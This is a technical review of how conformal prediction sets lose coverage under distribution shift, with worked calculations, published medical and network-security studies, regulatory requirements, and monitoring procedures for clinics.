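Some papers, such as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), average the coverage gap over all error rates α. This can mislead a clinic that uses only one error rate, because coverage at the 90% threshold can drop by ten points while the average gap stays below one point.

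### What a small observed gap rules out

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 calibration scores and 500 scores from new patients, and the largest gap between their empirical distribution functions is 0.03. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects only if the gap exceeds 0.074, so the data pass, with a p-value of about 0.92.

To bound the loss of coverage, though, the clinic needs to know how large the true gap could be. The inequality behind the conditional martingale's margin also applies here. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed distribution of n scores is nowhere further than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) from the true one. If δ is 2.5% for each sample, the allowance is 0.047 for the calibration scores and 0.066 for the new ones. With 95% confidence, the true gap is therefore at most

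0.03 + 0.047 + 0.066 = 0.143.

So the clinic can be sure of only about 76% coverage, not 90%. This calculation is cautious because it assumes that both samples are off by the maximum amount in opposite directions. A large-sample approximation would put the limit at roughly 0.10 and the assured coverage at about 80%. With the cautious method, the clinic could be sure of only 79% coverage even if the observed gap were zero.

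### Counting misses

The clinic needed the true labels of the 500 new patients to compute their scores, so it can also count how many of their prediction sets omit the true label. If 50 do, the estimated coverage is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from 87.4% to 92.6%. If the observed coverage were 87%, about the lowest possible with an observed gap of 0.03, the interval would run from 84% to 90%. In both cases, the clinic learns much more from the count than from the distance between the distributions.

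The band around the distributions is wider partly because it has to hold at every score, while coverage depends only on the threshold. The band also has to allow for sampling error in the calibration data. The count doesn't, because it measures the coverage of a threshold that was fixed before the new cases arrived.

A confidence interval for coverage of plus or minus 5 percentage points takes about 140 labelled patients, and one of plus or minus 1 point takes about 3,500. These patients have to be a random sample of those who get prediction sets, and the estimate applies to later patients only if they resemble this sample. The estimate also averages over all patients, so the clinic can miss a loss of coverage in one group unless it measures that group separately.

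### What the tests add

A clinic that has labels should measure coverage directly, but a test can still show that coverage is changing. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of the first 250 patients and 85% of the next 250. Overall coverage is 90%, which looks fine, but coverage may be lower for the following month's patients. Comparing the misses in the two halves at the 5% level would detect this change with about 96% power. Tests on the scores can detect some changes earlier than counting misses can.

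Without labels, the clinic can't rule out a concept shift, however many tests the data pass. Unless the clinic makes assumptions about how labels depend on inputs, only prediction sets that list every possible label are certain to contain the true one. If 5% of the sets do this, the clinic can be sure of only 5% coverage. In a post on conformal prediction in medicine, Jessica makes the same point about methods that are claimed to withstand shifts, writing that there is no "knowledge-free" way around a violation of exchangeability.

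A test of the inputs can still warn the clinic of a new scanner or a new group of patients months before the biopsy results arrive. If the clinic has good reason to believe that the relation between label and input is stable, passing a powerful test of the inputs is also evidence against a large loss of coverage. That reason has to come from outside the data, such as knowing that the definition of the disease and the laboratory's methods haven't changed.

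Barber and colleagues call it an open question whether a method could use the data to identify when coverage is likely to hold. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new case comes from a distribution completely unlike the old one.

### Using prediction sets only after a pass

Since a test can detect some harmful shifts, a clinic might decide to use prediction sets only for batches that pass. These batches aren't a random selection, which could in principle spoil the coverage guarantee. But if the data are exchangeable, the effect is small. The probability of a miss is at most 10%, and the probability of a pass is at least 95%. Even if every miss occurred in a batch that passed,

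P(miss given a pass) = P(miss and pass) / P(pass) ≤ 10% / 95% = 10.5%.

This holds for any test with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, whichever data it uses. A test at the 20% level would have more power, but the limit on the miss rate would rise to 12.5%.

The same reasoning applies to streams. If a martingale raises an alarm at a wealth of 20, at least 95% of exchangeable streams have had no alarm by any given date, so the limit stays at 10.5% however long the clinic uses the model. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures eventually raise a false alarm on every exchangeable stream, so their limit rises over time, reaching 20% by the date when half of these streams have had an alarm.

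The benefit of testing depends on how often shifts occur and how harmful they are. Suppose the hospital group's sites are equally large, coverage is 83.3% at sites with a shift and 90% at the others, and passing the test doesn't change the miss rate within either kind of site. Without a test, the overall miss rate is 11.3%. If only the sites that pass use the sets, it is 10.6%. Testing therefore removes about half of the misses in excess of 10%, but it also withholds the sets from four sites in every hundred where they were reliable.

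### Testing for closeness

Clinics with little data pass an ordinary test most easily. But as samples grow, the test will eventually detect differences too small to matter. An equivalence test avoids both problems by reversing the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis becomes that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin, and it is rejected only if the data show that the difference is smaller. The probability of wrongly declaring two distributions close is then at most the significance level.

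For coverage, the clinic can do this by counting misses. Suppose its target is 90% and it tolerates a loss of 2 percentage points, so the null hypothesis is that coverage is 88% or lower. With 500 labelled patients, the clinic can reject this at the 5% level if at most 47 of their prediction sets omit the true label. But if coverage is exactly 90%, the expected number of misses is 50, so the clinic would pass only about 36% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need about 1,550 labelled patients. With a tolerance of 5 points, 280 would be enough.

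This one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test. A clinic that also wants to rule out needlessly large sets can add a second test, whose null hypothesis is that coverage is 92% or higher. If the clinic rejects both null hypotheses, it can conclude that coverage lies between 88% and 92%. Statisticians developed such pairs of tests to compare drugs, for example to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one.

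*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) applies the idea to whole distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy as the distance. One test assumes that the estimated distance is normally distributed. This is a poor approximation when the margin is small, so the test then declares closeness too often. The other test uses resampling to estimate how far each sample could be from its own population. It adds this allowance to the observed distance and declares closeness only if the total is below the margin, much like the calculation that gave 0.143. This second test controls errors better but has less power.

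A margin on the maximum mean discrepancy is hard to interpret for prediction sets because, unlike a margin on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between scores, it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points of coverage. But to show with the cautious band that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is below 0.05, the clinic would need more than 3,500 scores in each group, even if the observed gap were zero. Counting misses takes about 280 labels for the same tolerance.

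Liu and Gandy also suggest deriving the margin from the data, as the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power. This seems wrong for a clinic, because a small sample would lead to a wide margin even though the harm from missed diagnoses doesn't depend on the sample size.

### A closeness test without labels

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-inferiority test to check a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data.

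1. On old labelled cases, train a second model to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence.
2. Apply this second model to separate old test cases and to the new cases, and average its estimates in each group.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the average for the new cases is lower by more than a chosen margin.
4. Report "suitable" if the test rejects this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise.

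"Inconclusive" is a good word, because the cause may be a worse model or too few cases. The method performed well on satellite images from different years and regions. With a margin of zero, it never reported "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, though it sometimes did after smaller declines.

The 5% limit on wrong "suitable" reports holds only if the second model's estimates are right on average for the new cases too, or if the clinic knows how large their error is. Pouget and colleagues therefore advise collecting a small labelled sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. Suppose the clinic tolerates a loss of 3 points, and the second model overstates accuracy by 1 point on the old cases and by 4 points on the new ones. The adjusted margin is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the test has to show that the estimated accuracy hasn't fallen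 at all.

The labelled sample limits the adjustment's precision. With 100 labels, the error on the new cases would be uncertain by several percentage points. Pouget and colleagues designed the method for covariate shift and state that it doesn't address label shift. They also don't recommend it where each individual prediction has to be safe. A clinic could adapt it to coverage by training the second model to predict whether a prediction set contains the true label, but the adapted method would have the same weakness.

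### Small calibration sets

A pass can also give false reassurance when the patient population has not changed. An unlucky calibration sample can make the threshold too low for all later patients. The data are still exchangeable, so a valid test will usually pass, as it should.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated it many times for 90% coverage, each time on a different sample of the same size. With 10 images per sample, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and with 200 images, none did.

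Theory predicts almost the same result. For continuous scores, coverage falls below 1 − b with the same probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability b is at most α(n + 1) − 1, rounded down. For n = 10 and α = 0.1, this limit is 0, so coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The table gives results for other sample sizes.

| Calibration cases | Probability of a coverage below 85% | Coverage in the worst 5% of calibrations |
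|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | below 74% |
| 50 | 11% | below 83% |
| 200 | 1.5% | below 86% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | below 88% |

Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee suits a clinic that recalibrates with fresh data before each round of predictions, which few clinics can do. A clinic that calibrates only once can choose a higher threshold. With 200 calibration cases, using the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st ensures coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence, but it makes the sets larger. The clinic needs at least 29 calibration cases, because with fewer, even the largest score is too low a threshold to give that confidence.

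Counting misses also detects an unlucky threshold. If a clinic calibrated with ten cases and its true coverage was 80%, a count in 500 new labelled patients would typically give an estimate within 3.5 points of that. The higher threshold protects patients from the start, but only while the population stays the same. Although counting requires new labels, it measures the combined effect of an unlucky calibration sample and any later shift.

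## How have the tests been used as a safeguard in high-risk settings?

The evidence for using these tests as a safeguard comes mostly from retrospective studies, in which researchers apply a finished model to already labeled data from another hospital or year. They can use the labels to check whether a test's alarm would have been right, but they can't tell whether it would have protected anyone.

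### A rejection with coverage intact

Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, ran a batch test before evaluating their prediction sets on outside data. Their model uses gene activity to assign diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a common blood cancer, to one of three subtypes. Patients with one subtype, molecular high-grade, tend not to respond to the standard treatment. The researchers built the model and its prediction sets, which had a coverage target of 95%, from a collection with 1,032 classified samples.

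The outside data were 789 samples from another collection, measured with the same type of gene array. The maximum mean discrepancy between the collections was only 0.0011, but a permutation test rejected exchangeability at the 5% level (p = 0.017).

The sets omitted the true subtype for 26 of the 789 samples, a coverage of 96.7% (95% confidence interval about 95% to 98%), so the shift did not harm average coverage. The sets also worked for flagging samples for review. The model's single best answer was wrong for 129 samples, and 112 of these had a set with more than one subtype. About 38% of all samples had such a set, and the model was wrong for roughly 37% of them, compared with 3.5% of the rest.

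Papangelou and colleagues were therefore justified by the labels in keeping the sets for these samples. The test result was evidence against keeping them, but it did not change the decision. Papangelou and colleagues also claim to have proved that their classifier generalises to data with different distributions, but one outside collection measured on the same type of array is not enough to show this. The high-grade subtype made up only a sixth of the original classified samples, so a hospital would need to count misses for that subtype separately.

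In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on blood-cell images from 78 patients and tested it on 2,000 images from another collection. They measured coverage with the original threshold, then recalibrated on half of the outside images and measured coverage again on the other half.

| Target | Original collection | Outside images, original threshold | Outside images, recalibrated |
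|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 80.4% |

Recalibration had nothing to restore, because coverage had not fallen. The model's accuracy did fall, from about 99% to 94%.

At the 95% target, 946 of the 1,000 recalibrated sets contained the true cell type and the other 54 were empty, so laboratory staff can see every miss and send it for review. This would be very reassuring, but the results at the 80% target are hard to reconcile with the model's 94% accuracy. At that target, 196 sets were empty and 40 contained two or more cell types. A set can contain two types only if the probability cutoff is 50% or lower, so the 196 images with empty sets all had a highest probability below 50%. If those probabilities were accurate, the model would be wrong on at least 98 of these images, but an accuracy of 94% allows only about 60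 errors in 1,000.

The outside images also came from healthy people, and Mehmood and colleagues removed the leukaemia cell types from the labels the model could predict before the comparison. The result therefore does not measure coverage for leukaemia cells, which matter most.

### A faint difference and a loss of coverage

In a study of pancreatic cancer, the inputs hardly differed between two collections of tumours, but coverage was far below target. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 140 tumours to distinguish two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They then applied it to 150 tumours from another collection.

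A domain classifier using the genes that define the subtypes could barely tell the old and new collections apart. Its area under the curve was 0.58, meaning that it would rank a random new tumour as more likely to be new than a random old one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The collection accounted for 1.0% of the variation in these genes and the subtype for 32.6%. The share of the more common subtype fell from 57% to 49%, which would not be significant in a standard two-sample test (p ≈ 0.18).

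Coverage was 84.7% against a target of 95%, both before and after weighting the calibration scores for covariate shift. One likely reason is that the new collection had more borderline tumours. The median difference between the two subtype scores that determined each tumour's label was 0.39 in the new collection, compared with 0.61 in the original.

Yasar and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to a breach of exchangeability, but the small calibration set may explain much of it. They used a separate threshold for each subtype, and the rarer one had only nine calibration samples. Even with the threshold set at the largest of nine scores, coverage for that subtype would average 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between calibration sets. With thirty samples of the rarer subtype, coverage rose to 93.3% at the 95% target but was only 82.0% at the 90% target. The long-run coverage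 of a threshold from thirty samples still varies by about 5 points, so this experiment can't clearly distinguish a shift from an unlucky calibration set.

Recalibrating on 37 labelled samples from the new collection worked better. Averaged over 20 random splits, coverage was 98.4% at the 95% target and 89.3% at the 80% target. But a pathologist would have to decide whenever a tumour's set was empty or contained both subtypes, which happened for about 61% of tumours at the 95% target and 7% at the 80% target. A hospital has to check that it has enough pathologists before it promises 95% coverage.

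A model can also be useless even when its coverage is near the target. Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-aware molecular screening for drug-induced liver injury in predictive toxicology*, predicted from a drug's chemical structure whether it can injure the liver. Their target coverage was 90%, and the average on held-out molecules from the original 475 was 94.9%. It was 89.1% and 80.1% on two outside collections, from which they had removed molecules with the same chemical core as the original ones.

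The model's area under the curve was only about 0.60 on both collections, although the first outside result looks acceptable. A weak model can reach its coverage target by rarely excluding a label. Jin and colleagues conclude that users must recalibrate for each new chemical library. A laboratory should also check how often the sets contain a single label, and how often that label is right.

### Refusing unfamiliar patients

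COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it, applies a conformal check to each patient. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) developed and tested it on records of 515,720 patients from two American healthcare systems. The system condenses a patient's record into a description that is less sensitive to missing measurements, then compares it with reference examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the patient is too unlike the examples, the system reports "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

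The table shows how often it refused to make a prediction across the hospitals' patient groups. Each patient stay contains many prediction times.

| Unit | Times without sepsis | Times with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER can withhold a prediction for a patient at one time and make one at the next. In the median patient group, it withheld every prediction in the sepsis period for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

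In the second hospital's intensive care unit, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a full 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. But the ordinary network lacked both COMPOSER's check and its method for handling missing measurements. Refusing a random quarter of predictions would remove only about a quarter of the false alarms, so either the check mostly refused predictions that would have been false alarms, or other parts of the system accounted for much of the reduction.

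*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced the COMPOSER prediction model. Its introduction was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the hospital death rate. The departments introduced the whole system at once, so the study can't show whether the death rate would have fallen as much without the conformal check.

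The check looks for unusual patients and doesn't test whether the population has changed. To detect such a change, Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the weekly or monthly refusal rate and following a prepared plan for changing the model if the rate rises. A hospital that does this should compare patients rather than individual predictions, because predictions for the same patient are strongly dependent on each other.

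Staff also need to know what a refusal means. If the screen shows no alarm after a refusal, a nurse may think the patient's risk is low. Shashikumar and colleagues propose sorting refused cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that staff could, for example, order missing laboratory tests.

### The refusal rate as an alarm

In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, a study of computer networks, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) show how much a refusal rate can reveal when coverage collapses. They trained models to recognise harmless traffic and six kinds of attack, using recordings from 2017 and 2018, with one year for training and the other for testing. The recordings came from test networks that researchers had built, so this was an experiment and not a record of a deployed system. Zhang and colleagues' monitoring of a small language model was also an experiment.

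The prediction sets had a target of 90% for each kind of traffic. A connection was refused if its set did not contain exactly one label, and an analyst would have to examine it. The refusal rate was about 10% on data from the training year. The table shows the results for a model based on decision trees in the other year.

| Training year and test year | Coverage | Refused | Correct when not refused |
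|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, then 2018 | 15.3% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| 2018, then 2017 | 26.3% | 53.8% | 42.3% |

In the first row, the model gave a single label to 15.6% of connections and was right about 97.9% of those. These correct labels account for all of the 15.3% coverage. The other sets almost never contained the true label, so most were probably empty, which made the failure easy to see. Only about 0.3% of all connections received a single wrong label.

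In the second row, the refusal rate also rose sharply, but about 27% of all connections received a single wrong label. A network operator who examined only the refused connections would have been reasonably safe in the first case but would have missed all of these errors in the second. The refusal rate indicated that something had changed, but not whether the remaining predictions were reliable.

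It still did better than two common ways of estimating accuracy without labels. One counts how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on old data. This method estimated 100% accuracy for a neural network that labelled all traffic as harmless and missed every attack. The other counts how often two models agree, which they can do when both are wrong, and agreement was also highest for this network.

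Ahmed and colleagues report that the refusal rate rose in all twelve of their trials and recommend it as the main alarm. But every trial involved a large shift, so they did not measure false alarms. Their argument that overconfidence can't distort the refusal rate also seems wrong. If a model assigns a very high probability to "harmless" for every connection, each set can contain just that label, making the refusal rate zero. Their tabulated conformal results are for models based on decision trees, so these results don't show that the refusal rate would have exposed the neural network that missed every attack.

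The collapse happened partly because the attackers' tools had changed. An estimate of the new label frequencies that assumed a pure label shift put harmless traffic at 75%, when it was actually 28.5%. Correcting the predictions with this estimate would have made them worse.

### Patients released without review

Some hospitals might use prediction sets to decide which patients a doctor needs to see. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines such a rule for patients with lung cancer, using a model that estimates the risk of a harmful event.

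| Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|
| Only "no event" | Release without review |
| Only "event" | Urgent review |
| Both labels, or neither | Ordinary review |

In the hospital data, 22.8% of patients had the event, or 228 out of 1,000. Coverage of 90% allows 100 misses, and all 100 could be patients who have the event. Coverage among patients with the event would then be only 56%. If the prediction sets for those 100 patients contained only "no event", the hospital would release 44% of the patients it most needed to see, even though overall coverage stayed at 90%.

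This can happen because a single threshold depends mainly on the 772 patients without the event. Li and colleagues also tried correcting the model's predicted risks so that their average matched the lower event rate in the new data. This reduced the number of reviews by releasing more patients, including some who later had the event. A hospital that looked only at coverage and workload would have considered the change an improvement.

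A separate threshold for each label protects patients better, but at a target of 90%, the rule can't release anyone from review if fewer than nine calibration patients had the event. Li and colleagues' data had too few events for a useful release rule, so separate thresholds sent nearly all patients back to review.

Checking the releases takes more patients than setting the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the rule releases fewer than 10% of patients with the event, the hospital needs 29 patients with the event, even if the rule releases none of them. At an event rate of 22.8%, the hospital must follow about 127 patients to get 29 with the event. These patients must be different from those used for calibration and for correcting the risks, so Li and colleagues divide their labelled patients into three separate groups.

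### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its high-risk category includes many medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. Once the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance under a written monitoring plan. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If that organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and suspend use.

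The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses drift through its rules for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the FDA also warns that performance can change as patients and data change, and encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance.

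Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance mentions exchangeability tests or prescribes a statistical method for detecting drift. A manufacturer could include such a test in its monitoring plan, but a passed test alone would be weak evidence of continued accuracy. The plan would also have to state which error rates matter and what the manufacturer will do after an alarm. For example, a statistical signal such as COMPOSER's refusal rate could trigger a change that the manufacturer has already planned.

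### Checks before use

The first clinic, with 200 patients a month and a target of 90%, could prepare as follows.

1. **Choose the errors that matter.** The clinic sets a tolerance for overall coverage and a separate limit for the worst error, such as releasing an ill patient. It also names a senior doctor who has the authority to withdraw the prediction sets.
2. **Label a local sample.** Staff establish the true condition of randomly chosen local patients and count the misses. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this takes about 280 patients. Ill patients need their own count, so the clinic may have to label more of them.
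3. **Recalibrate if necessary.** If coverage is too low, the clinic recalibrates on some of the labelled patients and measures coverage again on others.
4. **Test the data in their original order.** A batch test compares the local inputs and scores with the calibration data. Its main use at this stage is to find differences that the clinic can explain, such as a different scanner or a missing measurement.
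5. **Rehearse the alarm.** The clinic runs its monitor on past months without showing the results to doctors. Frequent alarms in months without a known change suggest that dependence between cases is causing false ones. The clinic can then sample old records so that 30% of the patients are ill instead of 10%, and see how soon the monitor reacts.

The local count in step 2 comes before the batch test because its result can take precedence over the test result. In the lymphoma study, the prediction sets had good coverage even though the test rejected exchangeability. The collections in the pancreatic study looked similar, but the sets did not reach their target coverage.

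### Checks during use and the response to an alarm

During use, a simple check first screens each case for missing inputs and an empty prediction set. A population-level monitor then tracks the inputs, the model's outputs and the refusal rate, none of which requires labels. Each month, the clinic also selects a random sample of patients for labelling, including patients the model cleared.

The table gives a possible division of responsibility.

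| Signal | Who acts first | What happens to predictions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs or an empty set | The patient's doctor | The doctor decides without the set |
| Alarm from inputs, outputs or refusals | The data team, on the same day | Doctors can see the sets, but nobody is released because of one |
| A confirmed fault in a scanner or program | The technical staff | The clinic withdraws the sets for affected patients and checks earlier ones |
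| Misses above the tolerance | The senior doctor | The clinic withdraws the sets until it has recalibrated and checked them |

After an alarm without labels, the data team should first look for simple causes, such as a software update, a changed unit of measurement or a new source of referrals. If it finds none within a few days, the clinic should label a random sample of recent patients.

The restriction on releases matters because labels can take months. If biopsies take three months and the share of ill patients has risen to 30%, the sets will omit the illness of about 72 patients in that time, compared with 24 before the change. Reviewing everyone protects these patients and keeps the flag, which may still help doctors find others. The clinic has to plan for the extra reviews, because staff who can't keep up will be tempted to ignore the alarm.

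After recalibrating, the clinic should restart the monitor with reference data from the new population. Otherwise the monitor will keep flagging a change the clinic has already dealt with.

### Handling late labels

Labels that arrive early are seldom a random sample. In the first clinic, a biopsy might confirm an illness within a month, while a patient counts as healthy only after a year without symptoms. After three months, all the available labels would come from ill patients. The sets contain the true label for 60% of ill patients, so coverage would appear to be 60% even if it were still 90% across all patients. A monitor that used labels as they arrived would raise a false alarm.

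To avoid this, the clinic should choose the sample when it makes the predictions, group patients by the month of prediction, and wait until nearly all the labels for a month are known. It can monitor ill patients sooner if it compares their error rate with the earlier rate for ill patients rather than with the overall target.

Some labels will never arrive. Suppose 100 patients are in the sample, 90 have labels, and nine of those 90 had sets that omitted the true label. The error rate in the sample is between 9% and 19%, depending on the ten missing labels, and sampling error widens that range. If the clinic's limit is 15%, it can't count this as a pass and should try to trace the missing patients.

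Treatment can also change the label. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alarm will look false in the record. The clinic should record what doctors did after each prediction and have a specialist review such cases. Otherwise it might count prevented cases as false alarms and recalibrate the model to correct them.
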